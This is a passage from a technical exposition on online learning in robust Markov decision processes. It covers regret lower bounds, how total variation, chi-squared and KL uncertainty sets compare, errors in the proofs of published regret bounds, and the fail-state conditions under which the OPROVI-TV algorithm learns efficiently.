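The theorem still allows the learner some robust guarantee. In the two-state example, every policy has a robust value of at least 2.50 in both environments, and a policy that tosses a coin in the bad state has 2.54 in both. But the learner can't be sure of the 2.58 it could get if it knew which environment it was in.

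Enlarging the uncertainty set to cover both environments would not help. As in Grand-Clément's coin-toss example, a rectangular set would also allow both actions to be bad, so every policy would have a robust value of 2.50.

How much the result matters in practice depends on the radius and the acceptable error. With a radius of 0.01 and the same $p$ and $q$, the wrong action lowers the robust value by only 0.004, so any policy is good enough if an error of 0.01 is acceptable. In a single three-step copy, this loss is always below 0.25. It approaches 0.25 as $p$ approaches 1 with $\rho=q=0.5$, and the best robust value is then about 2.

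The proof depends on two features of the setting. First, the learner can't choose its state; with a generative model, it could query the bad state directly. Second, the plain definition of total variation allows next states that have nominal probability zero. If the designer excluded them, the good state could never lead to the bad one, and every policy would have a robust value of 3.

### When the bad state is merely very rare

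Lu and colleagues also describe a variant in which the good state leads to the bad one with a tiny probability, such as $2^{-H}$. The nominal dynamics can now reach both states, so even the stricter definition of total variation allows the worst case to move 0.2 of probability to the bad state. The learner will eventually find out from the data which action is better, but this may take exponentially many episodes.

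To see how the regret behaves, call the tiny probability $\beta$ and go back to the three-step episode. Whatever its policy, the learner reaches the bad state at step 2 with probability $\beta$ per episode. Before its first visit, it still has no information about which environment it is in, and the two expected losses still add up to at least 0.08 per episode. The probability that it has made no visit before episode $k$ is $(1-\beta)^{k-1}$. Adding up over the episodes and halving the total gives

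$$\max_{\theta}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Regret}_{\mathcal{M}_\theta}(K)\big]\;\ge\;0.04\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-\beta)^{k-1}\;=\;0.04\,\frac{1-(1-\beta)^K}{\beta}.$$

When $K$ is far below $1/\beta$, the bound is close to $0.04K$, so the learner is hardly better off than if the bad state were unreachable. For much larger $K$, the bound levels off at $0.04/\beta$.

The learner needs only a few visits to the bad state to identify the better action. Suppose it tries action 0 there ten times and concludes that action 0 is better if at least eight attempts lead to the good state. It will be right with probability about 0.93 in $\mathcal{M}_0$ and 0.95 in $\mathcal{M}_1$. However, collecting those ten visits can take a very long time. In a 30-step episode made of ten copies, the learner has ten chances to reach the bad state at a point where its action matters. If each chance has probability $2^{-30}$, or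 about one in a billion, the learner needs roughly 100 million episodes per visit, and a billion for ten visits.

He et al. construct related examples for TV, χ² and KL sets, in which the probability of visiting a critical state is exponentially small in training but substantial in the worst case. With $A$ actions, the supremal visitation ratio is $2^{2A}$, and every learner has regret of order $2^A\sqrt{K}$ on at least one example. Up to constants, the average shortfall is $2^A/\sqrt{K}$, which becomes small only when $K$ is well above $4^A$, or about a million for ten actions.

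### An earlier claim of efficient learning

These results conflict with a claim in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*, which Jing Dong and three colleagues released in September 2022, about 18 months before the theorem appeared. They presented an optimistic algorithm for online learning and claimed that its robust regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$. They assumed that every nominal transition has a positive probability, but stated that the size of this probability does not appear in their bound.

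The variant with a rare bad state contradicts the claim, because we can give every transition in it a positive probability and still make $\beta$ as small as we like. The original two-state example is not a counterexample, because its good state never leads to the bad one, which violates the assumption.

Suppose the regret were at most $C\sqrt{K}$, where $C$ may depend on the radius and on the numbers of states, actions and steps, but not on $\beta$. After $K=1/\beta$ episodes, the lower bound above is at least $0.025K$, so $C$ would have to be at least $0.025\sqrt{K}$. This is 250 for $\beta=10^{-8}$ and 25,000 for $\beta=10^{-12}$, although the problem still has two states, two actions and three steps. No fixed $C$ is large enough for every $\beta$. Adding logarithmic factors in $K$ to the bound would not change this, since they grow much more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$. So any valid regret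 bound for this class of problems must get worse as the critical state gets rarer.

Lu and colleagues trace the error to a misuse of Lemma 12 in the 2022 paper. The proof takes expectations under the shifted dynamics and then applies this lemma, which covers only state-action pairs that the learner visits. Such proofs usually add up estimation errors of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of earlier visits to a pair. Each new visit increases $n$, so the errors over $K$ visits add up to only about $2\sqrt{K}$. Under the shifted dynamics of the two-state example, the bad state contributes to the sum in every episode with a weight of 0.2, but its $n$ stays at zero because the learner never goes there. If we count zero visits as one, as is common, the bad state's terms add up to $0.2K$, so the sum grows linearly in $K$ instead of at the $\sqrt{K}$ rate.

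A later version of *Online Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. In a footnote, He and colleagues report "essential flaws" in the proofs of its Lemmas A.2 and C.5 and consider its results invalid. The footnote does not explain the flaws, and the lemmas are numbered differently from those in the 2022 version, so it is unclear whether both groups of critics mean the same mistake.

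No correction is known. The abstract of the 2024 version still claims the first regret bound for online robust Markov decision processes, and the paper's page in the ML Anthology, an online archive, has no correction notice. Lu and colleagues kept their objection to the 2022 version when they revised their own paper in July 2026. If the 2024 bound also omits the smallest transition probability, the rare-state variant contradicts it too, regardless of how the bound was proved.

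## Does it matter how changes in the dynamics are measured?

The impossibility theorem of Lu and colleagues relies on a transition that never occurs in training. Total variation sets allow such a transition, but χ² and KL sets of finite radius do not, so they rule out support shift.

Two published claims conflict on whether states that are rare in training can still cause trouble. Ghosh and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that χ² and KL sets "are not affected by rarely visited states", and gave a regret bound for χ² sets that is polynomial in episode length. However, the earlier lower bounds of He and colleagues also cover these sets.

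### Raising a single rare transition

Let $p$ be the nominal probability of a transition and $q$ its highest probability under any member of the uncertainty set. (The definitions of the three distances used these letters the other way around.) Under total variation, $q=\min(p+\rho,1)$.

For a χ² set, adding $q-p$ to one next state means taking the same amount from the others. The cheapest way is to shrink all the others in the same proportion, so we can treat them as a single outcome with nominal probability $1-p$. The divergence is then

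$$\frac{(q-p)^2}{p}+\frac{(q-p)^2}{1-p}=\frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

Setting this equal to $\rho$ gives

$$q=p+\sqrt{\rho\,p\,(1-p)}.$$

For a KL set, $q$ is the larger solution of $q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\rho$, which has no simple formula but is easy to find numerically. With a radius of 0.1, the three sets allow the following.

| Nominal probability | Highest under TV | Highest under χ² | Highest under KL |
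|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| 0.000001 | 0.100 | 0.00032 | 0.012 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.100 | 0.00001 | 0.0068 |

As the transition's probability $p$ shrinks, the TV limit hardly changes. The KL limit falls very slowly, roughly like $1/\log(1/p)$, while the χ² limit falls like $\sqrt{p}$.

The square root matters because a state with nominal visitation probability $d$ contributes roughly $q/\sqrt{Kd}$ to the error after $K$ episodes. When a single transition from the start leads to the state, $d=p$, and for a χ² set

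$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{p}}=\sqrt{p}+\sqrt{\rho(1-p)}\;\le\;\sqrt{1+\rho}.$$

With a radius of 0.1, this quantity is at most 1.05, however rare the state is. The corresponding quantity in ordinary reinforcement learning is $\sqrt{p}$, which is at most 1. A single transition under a χ² set therefore adds almost no difficulty, and to that extent Ghosh and colleagues are right.

Their remark does not hold for KL sets, even for one transition. At a nominal probability of one in a billion, $q/\sqrt{p}$ is about 215 for KL and 3,200 for TV. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of this quantity, so the KL set still requires a very large number of episodes.

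### Small changes compound

Episodes usually have many steps, and the worst-case dynamics can differ from the nominal dynamics at every step. For example, suppose an agent moves along a chain of states where its actions have no effect until the end. At each step, it continues to the next state with nominal probability $p$. Otherwise it moves to a safe state, stays there and collects a reward of 1 at the last step of the episode. If it reaches the end of the chain, it chooses between two actions. The better one leads to a final reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the worse one with probability 0.8; otherwise the reward is 0.

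Even the better action leaves the agent worse off than the safe state would, so the worst-case dynamics keep it on the chain as far as they can. To make continuation certain, they must change $(p,1-p)$ into $(1,0)$. The distance between these distributions is

$$\mathrm{TV}=1-p,\qquad \chi^2=\frac{(1-p)^2}{p}+(1-p)=\frac{1-p}{p},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\log\frac1p.$$

The worst-case probability of continuation can therefore be 1 if $p$ is at least $1-\rho$ for total variation, $1/(1+\rho)$ for χ² or $e^{-\rho}$ for KL. At a radius of 0.1, these thresholds are almost the same.

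| Set, radius 0.1 | Smallest $p$ that allows certain continuation | Steps until nominal completion is rarer than one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.900 | 132 |
| χ² | 0.909 | 145 |
| KL | 0.905 | 139 |

The choice of measure makes very little difference here, although it made a large difference for a single rare transition. No step of the chain involves a rare transition. The worst-case dynamics only have to remove a safe exit with a nominal probability of about 0.1, which is a small change under all three measures. The last state is rare only because the agent must miss that exit more than a hundred times in a row to reach it.

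With a larger radius, the chain can be shorter. At a χ² radius of 1, the worst-case dynamics can make continuation certain even if its nominal probability is $p=\tfrac12$. A chain of 20 such steps is completed in about one in a million episodes ($2^{-20}$) under nominal dynamics, but in every episode in the worst case.

### The final choice still matters

With the χ² measure at radius 1, the gap between the two final actions is twice its nominal size, so the learner can still lose by not knowing which is better. It would lose nothing if the radius were large enough to make both actions equally bad. If an action succeeds with nominal probability $g$, its worst-case probability of success at radius $\rho$ is $g-\sqrt{\rho g(1-g)}$, or zero if this is negative. At radius 1, the better action therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the worse one from 0.8 to 0.4.

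The same chain works for the other two measures if the radius is the smallest one that makes continuation certain at $p=\tfrac12$. The TV figures assume that the worst-case dynamics can only reweight transitions that occur under the nominal dynamics.

| Set | Radius | Robust value with the better action | Robust value with the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| χ² | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
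| KL | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

These are also the robust values at the start of the chain, because the agent always reaches the end under the worst-case dynamics. Under the nominal dynamics, the wrong choice lowers the return by 0.1 in one episode out of a million, or by about 0.0000001 per episode on average.

Now suppose that there are two versions of the chain, with the better action being action 0 in one and action 1 in the other. Until the learner reaches the last state, its data have the same distribution in both. With the χ² set, its expected losses in the two versions add up to 0.2 per episode, and the argument used for the rare bad state in the previous section gives

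$$\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Regret}_{\theta}(K)\big]\;\ge\;0.1\,\frac{1-(1-\beta)^K}{\beta},\qquad \beta=2^{-20}.$$

In one of the versions, the robust regret is on average at least 9,500 after 100,000 episodes, or nearly 0.1 per episode, and at least 64,000 after a million. Exploration can't help, since no action changes the chance of staying on the chain.

No problem with a χ² set can compound faster than this chain. Compare the probability of a whole path under the worst-case dynamics with its nominal probability. For one step, the nominal average of the squared ratio is $1+\chi^2$, so it is at most $1+\rho$. The ratios multiply along the path, and after $h-1$ steps the average is at most $(1+\rho)^{h-1}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, for every policy and every state at step $h$,

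$$\frac{q_h^{\pi}(s)}{\sqrt{d_h^{\pi}(s)}}\;\le\;(1+\rho)^{(h-1)/2}.$$

The two sides are equal at the end of a chain with $p=1/(1+\rho)$. The possible damage under a χ² set therefore depends jointly on the radius and the number of steps. A small radius protects well in a short episode but very little in a long one.

### The ORVIT algorithm

Ghosh and colleagues first called their algorithm RVI-*f*, for robust value iteration with an *f*-divergence, the family of measures that includes χ² and KL. Ghosh, Atia and Wang renamed it Optimistic Robust Value Iteration in *ORVIT*, the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026. The algorithm learns only from episodes in the nominal environment and repeats three stages.

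First, it estimates the nominal transition probabilities from counts of past transitions. If it has never tried an action in a state, the published version assigns equal probability to every next state.

The algorithm then plans backwards from the end of the episode. For each state and action, it applies the robust Bellman equation to the estimated probabilities, then adds a bonus to get an upper estimate and subtracts the same bonus to get a lower one. The bonus is supposed to be large enough that the true robust value lies between the two estimates with high probability. For χ² sets, the bonus depends on the number of past trials, the estimated variance of the next state's value and the current gap between the two estimates. For KL sets, it also grows as the smallest estimated transition probability falls.

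Finally, the learner runs one episode, taking the action with the highest upper estimate in each state, and adds the new transitions to its data. After $K$ episodes, the algorithm returns a policy picked at random from those it has used. The lower estimates are used in the χ² bonus and the proof of the regret bound, but they do not directly affect the choice of actions.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the stated bounds on robust regret are, up to logarithmic factors,

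$$\chi^2:\ \sqrt{H^4(1+\rho)\,SAK},\qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}:\ \sqrt{\frac{H^4e^{2H^2}SAK}{P_{\min}\,\rho^2}}.$$

Here $P_{\min}$ is a lower bound on every positive nominal transition probability. The χ² bound implies a sample complexity of about $H^5(1+\rho)SA/\varepsilon^2$ transitions for an error of $\varepsilon$. The bound for ORBIT, the earlier algorithm of He and colleagues, also contains the supremal visitation ratio. Ghosh and colleagues present avoiding this ratio as their main advance, since a designer cannot know it beforehand.

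The KL bound conflicts with the remark that rare states do no harm, because the bound grows as $P_{\min}$ falls. In the published version, Ghosh and colleagues omit the remark and attribute the KL factors to the difficulty of guarding against states with extremely low probability. They also concede that the bound is conservative for small radii. It goes to infinity as the radius shrinks to zero, even though the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. The exponential factor makes the bound uninformative for all but the shortest episodes. With five steps per episode, $e^{2H^2}$ is about $5\times10^{21}$, and the bound is worse than the trivial limit of $HK$ until the number of episodes is even larger than that.

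### Testing the χ² bound on the chain

The χ² bound has no exponential factor, so the chain can test it. The theorem covers every positive radius and makes no assumption about visits, and the chain is a problem of the kind it covers. A chain with $n$ steps has $n+4$ states, two actions and a horizon of $n+2$.

With χ² and radius 1, no policy has an error below 0.1 in both versions of the chain. A learner with a target error of 0.05 must therefore reach the last state at least once to do better than guessing. The table compares the average number of episodes until that first visit with the number that should be enough under the bound, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

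| Steps in the chain | Episodes sufficient according to the χ² bound | Average wait for the first visit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $9\times10^{9}$ | $1\times10^{6}$ |
| 60 | $1.5\times10^{12}$ | $1.2\times10^{18}$ |
| 100 | $1.8\times10^{13}$ | $1.3\times10^{30}$ |

The 20-step chain does not contradict the bound, which is loose enough to allow thousands of visits, but the longer chains do. At 60 steps, the learner would have about a one in a million chance of seeing the last state within the number of episodes that the bound gives as sufficient. A larger constant would only move the contradiction to a longer chain, because each added step doubles the wait while the bound grows polynomially. The logarithmic factors don't remove the contradiction either, since the logarithm of $2^n$ grows only in proportion to $n$.

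The χ² result is false as a bound with one constant for all problems. A bound of the form $C\sqrt{K}$ does hold for any single chain if $C$ may differ for each problem, because regret eventually stops growing once the learner has visited the last state often enough. But $C$ could then include a factor of $2^n$, which would make the stated sample complexity and the comparison with ORBIT meaningless.

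### Where the χ² proof fails

The published version refers readers to the extended one for the proofs. In the extended version of August 2025, Ghosh and colleagues bound the regret by adding up the gaps between the upper estimate $U$ and the lower estimate $L$. Part of the gap at one step comes from the gap at the next. If $p^w$ is the distribution in the uncertainty set that is worst for $L$, then

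$$\inf_{p}\mathbb{E}_{p}[U]-\inf_{p}\mathbb{E}_{p}[L]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{p^w}[U-L].$$

The right-hand side averages the next gap over worst-case transitions, while the learner collects data from nominal ones. A valid proof must therefore include the factor introduced by converting errors under nominal visitation into errors under worst-case visitation. In the χ² chain with $p=\tfrac12$, the worst case doubles the probability of continuing, so this factor is 2 per step, or $2^{20}$ over 20 steps.

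The χ² proof avoids this drawback. Ghosh and colleagues drop the term with $L$ and bound the difference by $\mathbb{E}_P[U]$, the average of the upper estimate under the nominal dynamics $P$. This inequality is correct because values are never negative, but $\mathbb{E}_P[U]$ is a whole value rather than a difference, so it doesn't shrink as the learner collects data.

They then subtract the gap at the next state the learner actually visits, and sum the differences over all steps and episodes. They apply the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to this sum, which shows that random terms with an average of zero add up to only about $\sqrt{K}$. But these terms average $\mathbb{E}_P[L]$, which is generally positive. The extended version calls the sequence a "submartingale" difference sequence, a term that allows for upward drift.

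In the chain, this drift is large. The learner soon learns about the safe state, and its lower estimate of that state's value approaches 1. Half of all first steps lead there, so the first step alone eventually adds about ½ per episode to the sum. The sum then grows in proportion to $K$, so the result gives only a linear bound, which every algorithm satisfies trivially.

A separate slip affects the polynomial part. The bonus contains a term of order $H^2S/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of past trials. Ghosh and colleagues sum this term to a total that does not grow with $K$. At a radius of 1, the correct sum is about $H^3S^{3/2}\sqrt{AK}$, roughly $HS$ times the stated bound.

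The KL proof instead keeps the gap $U-L$ and replaces the average under the worst-case dynamics with one under the nominal dynamics. This introduces a factor of $e^{H/\nu}$ per step, where $\nu$ is a lower limit on the variable in the KL dual formula. Over $H$ steps, the factors multiply to $e^{H^2/\nu}$. Setting $\nu=1$ and squaring gives the factor $e^{2H^2}$ in the stated bound.

The KL result therefore includes the kind of exponential term that the χ² result lacks. It also requires $\nu$ to stay above zero. This condition excludes the KL chain, because the best value of the dual variable is zero when the worst case makes continuation certain. The claim that no additional assumptions are needed is therefore false for KL sets.

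### What the lower bounds establish

He and colleagues prove that, for each of the three sets, every learning algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{C_{vr}K}$ on some problem, where $C_{vr}$ is the supremal visitation ratio. In their exponential examples the ratio is $2^{2A}$, so the regret is of order $2^A\sqrt{K}$.

If the loss per episode is at most 1, total regret is at most $K$. This bound can therefore hold only when $2^A\sqrt{K} \le K$, which requires at least $4^A$ episodes, up to constants. With fewer episodes, the learner has probably never seen the critical state, and its regret grows in proportion to $K$.

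Ghosh and colleagues adapt the construction for their lower bounds. The start state leads to the critical state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a safe state with a fixed reward of 1, whatever the agent does. In the critical state, the average reward depends on the action. Ignoring other factors, they obtain a regret of order $(q/\sqrt{p})\sqrt{K}$, provided that $K$ is at least $A/p$. For $p=4^{-A}$ and ten actions, this condition requires at least about ten million episodes.

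The construction has only one random transition, and for a χ² set $q/\sqrt{p}$ never exceeds $\sqrt{1+\rho}$, so it can produce exponential regret under χ² only if the radius grows too. Raising a probability of $4^{-10}$ to ½ in one step requires a TV radius of about 0.5 and a KL radius of about 6.2, but a χ² radius of about 262,000. The lemma by He and colleagues does not specify a radius, so it leaves open whether χ² sets of moderate radius can be exponentially hard. The chain shows that they can, because with a radius of 1 and $2A$ steps, its last state has a nominal probability of $4^{-A}$ and a worst-case probability of 1.

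Under χ² sets, a high visitation ratio makes a problem hard only if the worst-case probability is also large enough for mistakes to matter. Suppose a single transition has nominal probability $p = 10^{-12}$ and the radius is 1. The worst-case probability $q$ is about $10^{-6}$, so the visitation ratio is a million, but $q/\sqrt{p}$ is only about 1 and the state is no obstacle to learning. In the 20-step chain, the visitation ratio is about four million and the state does make learning hard.

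The lower bounds of Ghosh and colleagues do not settle the question in favour of χ², because their examples set $p$ to ½ for χ² sets and to at least ½ for KL sets. This makes the critical state common in training, so the examples do not test the effect of rare states. The KL lower bound is also stated inconsistently. The summary of contributions and the comparison table have $P_{\min}$ in the denominator, as in the upper bound, while the theorem has $1-P_{\min}$, which is close to 1 when $P_{\min}$ is small.

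The factors of $H$ and $S$ are also a problem. One step of the proof needs the number of episodes with a wrong action to reach $KSH/2$, but there are only $K$ episodes. The claim that ORVIT is nearly optimal therefore lacks support on both sides.

### Experiments on the Gambler's problem and Frozen Lake

Ghosh and colleagues tested ORVIT on two standard small problems. In the Gambler's problem, a player stakes part of a balance on each toss of a biased coin and tries to reach a target before going broke or running out of time. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid to a goal while avoiding holes. They used episodes of 40 and 80 steps, with a radius of 0.05 for χ² sets and 0.1 for KL sets, and averaged results over ten runs of about 2,000 episodes.

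ORVIT had lower robust regret than both ORBIT and UCB-VI, a standard algorithm that ignores robustness, and needed fewer episodes to reach a given accuracy. Its advantage increased with episode length.

These results are evidence that the algorithm works well on these two problems, but they provide little evidence about the disputed bound. Ghosh and colleagues report that the robust regret of UCB-VI also grew more slowly than the number of episodes, $K$. UCB-VI is designed to learn the best policy under nominal dynamics. If that policy were clearly worse than the best robust policy, its robust regret should eventually grow in proportion to $K$. The two policies may therefore be nearly equally good in these tests, unless 2,000 episodes were too few for the difference to show.

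The experiments also can't have used the χ² bonus at close to the size its formula suggests. In the Gambler's problem with 20 states and 40 steps, the term of order $H^2S/\sqrt{N}$ would stay above the largest possible value for all 2,000 episodes unless its constant were only a few thousandths. With a larger constant, every upper estimate would stay at its maximum, and the learner would have no basis for choosing one action over another.

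Finally, the χ² radius was too small for severe compounding. In an 80-step episode with a radius of 0.05, the longest chain has 78 steps and continues at each step with probability 0.952. A learner would complete it about once in 45 episodes, or more than 40 times in 2,000. With the KL radius of 0.1, it would complete the corresponding chain about once in 2,400 episodes, so a 2,000-episode run could easily end without reaching the last state.

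## Which assumptions about the worst case make learning possible?

In the hard examples so far, the worst-case dynamics lead the learner to a state it has hardly seen, where its return depends on an action it has had no chance to learn. Learning becomes much easier if the worst state for the learner is one where its actions make no difference. Two related assumptions guarantee this for total variation sets.

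### Fail states and the vanishing minimal value

A *fail state* has zero reward and leads only to other fail states, whatever the agent does. A robot that has fallen and cannot get up is in one. If $S_f$ is the set of fail states, the condition is

$$r_h(s,a)=0,\qquad P_h(S_f\,|\,s,a)=1\qquad\text{for every } s\in S_f \text{ and every } a,h.$$

Lu and colleagues use a weaker condition, the *vanishing minimal value*. It requires only that the lowest optimal robust value at the first step is zero:

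$$\min_{s}V_1^{\star}(s)=0.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if the best policy has a robust value of zero from some state, every other policy does too. A state can have a robust value of zero only if its reward is zero and its worst-case next states also have a robust value of zero.

Lu and colleagues use a two-step example to show that the two conditions differ. State $s_2$ has a reward of 1 and $s_1$ a reward of 0. The single action in $s_1$ leads to $s_2$ with probability $\rho$, so $s_1$ is not a fail state. But the radius of the uncertainty set is also $\rho$, so the worst-case dynamics can reduce this probability to zero, and the robust value of $s_1$ is zero. A state from which the agent might recover can therefore satisfy the weaker condition if recovery is unlikely enough for the worst-case dynamics to rule it out.

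### Why a worthless state removes the bottleneck

Suppose the worst-case dynamics for some policy make an ordinary next state $s'$ more likely than it was nominally, by an amount $e$. Now send that $e$ to a fail state instead. The total variation distance does not grow, because the change removes an excess of $e$ at $s'$ and adds at most $e$ at the fail state. The expected future value does not rise either, because the fail state is worth 0 and $s'$ is worth at least 0. So there is always a worst case in which only fail states gain probability:

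$$P_h^{w}(s'|s,a)\le P_h(s'|s,a)\qquad\text{for every } s'\notin S_f.$$

He et al. state this as a proposition and use it to explain why fail states help. Applying it at each step shows that an ordinary state's worst-case visitation probability $q$ never exceeds its nominal probability $d$. The state's contribution to the error, roughly $q/\sqrt{Kd}$ after $K$ episodes, is then at most $\sqrt{d/K}$, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Fail states may become far more likely than in training, but no action there can reduce the return. The same reasoning works under the weaker condition, where states whose optimal robust value is zero take the place of fail states.

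In the six-state example, only the choice in $s_1$ matters, and training reaches $s_1$ in 1% of episodes. Suppose that $s_4$ is a fail state, meaning that it has no reward and leads only to itself. If the uncertainty set can only reweight nominal transitions, the worst case still moves a third of the probability from $s_2$ to $s_1$, and a wrong action there loses about 0.114. Under the plain definition of total variation, the worst case can move that third straight to $s_4$. Episodes then reach $s_1$ at most 1% of the time, and a wrong action there loses less than 0.002.

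A fail state therefore helps only if the uncertainty set allows a jump to it from any state. He et al. introduce their divergences for distributions that add no new next states, but their dual formula for total variation takes the minimum over all states. This matches the definition of total variation without that restriction, and the proposition depends on it. Allowing transitions to unseen states makes learning possible here, although it makes the two-state example impossible to learn.

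### An equivalent set with bounded probability ratios

Lu and colleagues express the same idea as an identity. Let $q$ now be the nominal distribution of the next state, and let $V$ be a non-negative function whose lowest value is zero. Then

$$\inf_{\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\rho}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\;=\;(1-\rho)\inf_{p\,\le\, q/(1-\rho)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s').$$

The set on the right contains only next states that occur in training, and none of them is more than $1/(1-\rho)$ times as likely as it was nominally.

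The hurrying cart's last decision can lead to the fast lane, the slow lane or "stuck", with nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and values 1, 0.6 and 0. At a radius of 0.3, the worst-case expectation under total variation was 0.36. On the right-hand side, the three probabilities can be at most 0.857, 0.143 and 0.429. The expectation is lowest when "stuck" and the slow lane have their maximum probabilities, which leaves 0.429 for the fast lane. It is then 0.143 × 0.6 + 0.429 × 1 = 0.514, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.36 again.

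In the worst case, the agent ends up in a state with zero value with probability $\rho$. Otherwise, it gets the average of the nominal outcomes that remain after removing the best $\rho$ share.

The factor $1-\rho$ matters as much as the limit on the ratio. A ratio of $1/(1-\rho)$ at each step can compound to $(1-\rho)^{-h}$ over $h$ steps, which made the chain in the previous section exponentially hard. But the value at stake also shrinks by a factor of $1-\rho$ at each step, which offsets this growth.

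Lu and colleagues extend their method to designers who specify a ratio limit directly and discount future rewards by $\gamma$, but their result requires $\gamma\le 1-\rho$. A ratio limit rules out support shift, but without discounting it does not make learning easy. On the chain with $p=\tfrac12$, the worst-case dynamics can make continuation certain under a ratio limit of 2. The two final actions then succeed with probability 0.8 and 0.6, so a learner that has never completed the chain can still lose 0.2 per episode.

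### The OPROVI-TV algorithm

When the lowest value is zero, the dual formula for total variation becomes

$$\max_{\eta}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}[\min(V(s'),\eta)]-\rho\,\eta\big\}.$$

A learner can estimate every term in this simplified formula from nominal data. Lu and colleagues build their algorithm, Optimistic Robust Value Iteration for TV Robust Set (OPROVI-TV), on it. Like the later ORVIT, the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from counts, plans backwards with a bonus that gives upper and lower estimates of each robust value, and runs one episode with the actions that have the highest upper estimates. It caps the upper estimate at $\min(H,1/\rho)$ and keeps the lower estimate at or above zero.

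After $N$ trials of an action in a state, the bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c_1\,\iota\,\mathrm{Var}}{N}}+\frac{2}{H}\,\mathbb{E}[U-L]+\frac{c_2H^2S\,\iota}{N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt K},$$

where $U$ and $L$ are the upper and lower estimates at the next state, $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The variance is that of the midpoint between $U$ and $L$. If the possible next states have similar values, the variance is small and the learner needs few trials. The term with $\mathbb{E}[U-L]$ allows for the fact that those values are themselves uncertain. The term with $H^2S$ falls like $1/N$, so its sum over all of training grows only logarithmically.

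The simplified formula also makes the regret proof work. Write $f(V)$ for its result. Capping two values at the same $\eta$ can only bring them closer together, and the penalty $\rho\eta$ is the same for both, so

$$f(U)-f(L)\le\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}[U(s')-L(s')].$$

The uncertainty at one step is therefore at most the bonuses plus the next step's uncertainty, averaged under the dynamics that generate the data. For general sets, the average is instead over worst-case transitions, and the χ² proof of Ghosh and colleagues failed to overcome this obstacle.

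Lu and colleagues prove that the robust regret is at most of order $\sqrt{\min(H,1/\rho)\,H^2SAK}$, up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding number of episodes for an error of $\varepsilon$ is

$$\min\!\Big(H,\frac1\rho\Big)\cdot\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2},$$

provided that $\varepsilon$ is below a constant times $\min(1,1/(\rho H))$. At a radius of zero, this becomes $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning up to logarithms. The supremal visitation ratio does not appear in the bound. It may even be infinite, as it is when some policy never meets the fail state in training but does so in the worst case.

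### Why a larger radius can make learning cheaper

The factor $\min(H,1/\rho)$ falls as the radius grows. From any state, the worst-case dynamics can send probability $\rho$ to the least valuable next state, so only the remaining $1-\rho$ can preserve an advantage that one state has over another. If $G_h$ is the gap between the highest and lowest robust values at step $h$, then $G_h\le 1+(1-\rho)\,G_{h+1}$, and hence

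$$G_1\le\frac{1-(1-\rho)^H}{\rho}\le\min\!\Big(H,\frac1\rho\Big).$$

With 30 steps and a radius of 0.3, the gap is at most about 3.3 instead of 30. Values in a narrower range vary less from sample to sample, so the learner can estimate their averages from fewer episodes. The bound here is nine times smaller than at a radius of zero.

The saving applies to a fixed absolute error. Under the vanishing minimal value condition, the best robust return is at most 3.3, so an error of 0.3 matters much more than it would if the return could reach 30. If the target error is 1% of each problem's largest possible return, the bound is about $300{,}000\,SA$ episodes for the ordinary problem and nine times as many, $2.7$ million $SA$, for the robust one.

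### Does the lowest value have to be zero?

Suppose the designer adds 0.1 to every reward in a problem with a fail state. The fail state then earns 0.1 per step, the lowest value is $0.1H$, and neither condition holds as written. But every policy's return has risen by the same $0.1H$ under all dynamics in the set, so the regret is unchanged. The learner can simply subtract the constant again. (This assumes that the episode continues after a failure. If it ends there, the added 0.1 rewards the agent for surviving, and the problem really does change.)

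For a function $V$ with any lowest value $m$, the identity of Lu and colleagues becomes

$$\inf_{\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\rho}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=(1-\rho)\inf_{p\,\le\, q/(1-\rho)}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')+\rho\,m.$$

If the radius is the same for every state and action, the term $\rho m$ shifts all values at a given step equally and does not affect which action is best. In the warehouse, the value of being stuck affected the choice in the slow lane only because hurrying gets the cart stuck 30% of the time in training, so a cart that hurries collects the data it needs.

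The two-state example shows that the learner needs to know the lowest value, but that knowing it is not enough. The learner can know that the bad state's optimal robust value is 0.70 without knowing which action achieves it.

When rewards are non-negative and the lowest value is zero, no policy can fall below that value, whereas a policy can fall below a known positive minimum. A positive minimum would work equally well if the learner also had a way of acting, such as a tested recovery routine, that secured this value from every state it could not explore. The term $\rho m$ would then cancel when one compares the learner's policy with the best one, and only states that training can reach would contribute to the gap.

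Adding an artificial fail state that the nominal dynamics never reach would satisfy the assumption, but it can change the robust problem. Lu and colleagues point out that the addition is harmless in ordinary reinforcement learning. With a positive radius, however, the worst-case dynamics can shift probability to the new state. In the two-state example at a radius of 0.2, every policy then has a robust value of 2.44 and zero regret, although the wrong action still loses 0.08 in the original problem. The learner's guarantee of 2.44 is valid but lower than the 2.50 that every policy was already sure to reach in the original problem.

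The same happens when a designer treats a recoverable setback as final. The assumption holds for a robot that falls and stops, but not for one that could learn to get up, unless the worst case would prevent it from getting up anyway. If the designer treats every fall as final, the theorem applies, but only because the new objective doesn't reward getting up.

### Large state spaces

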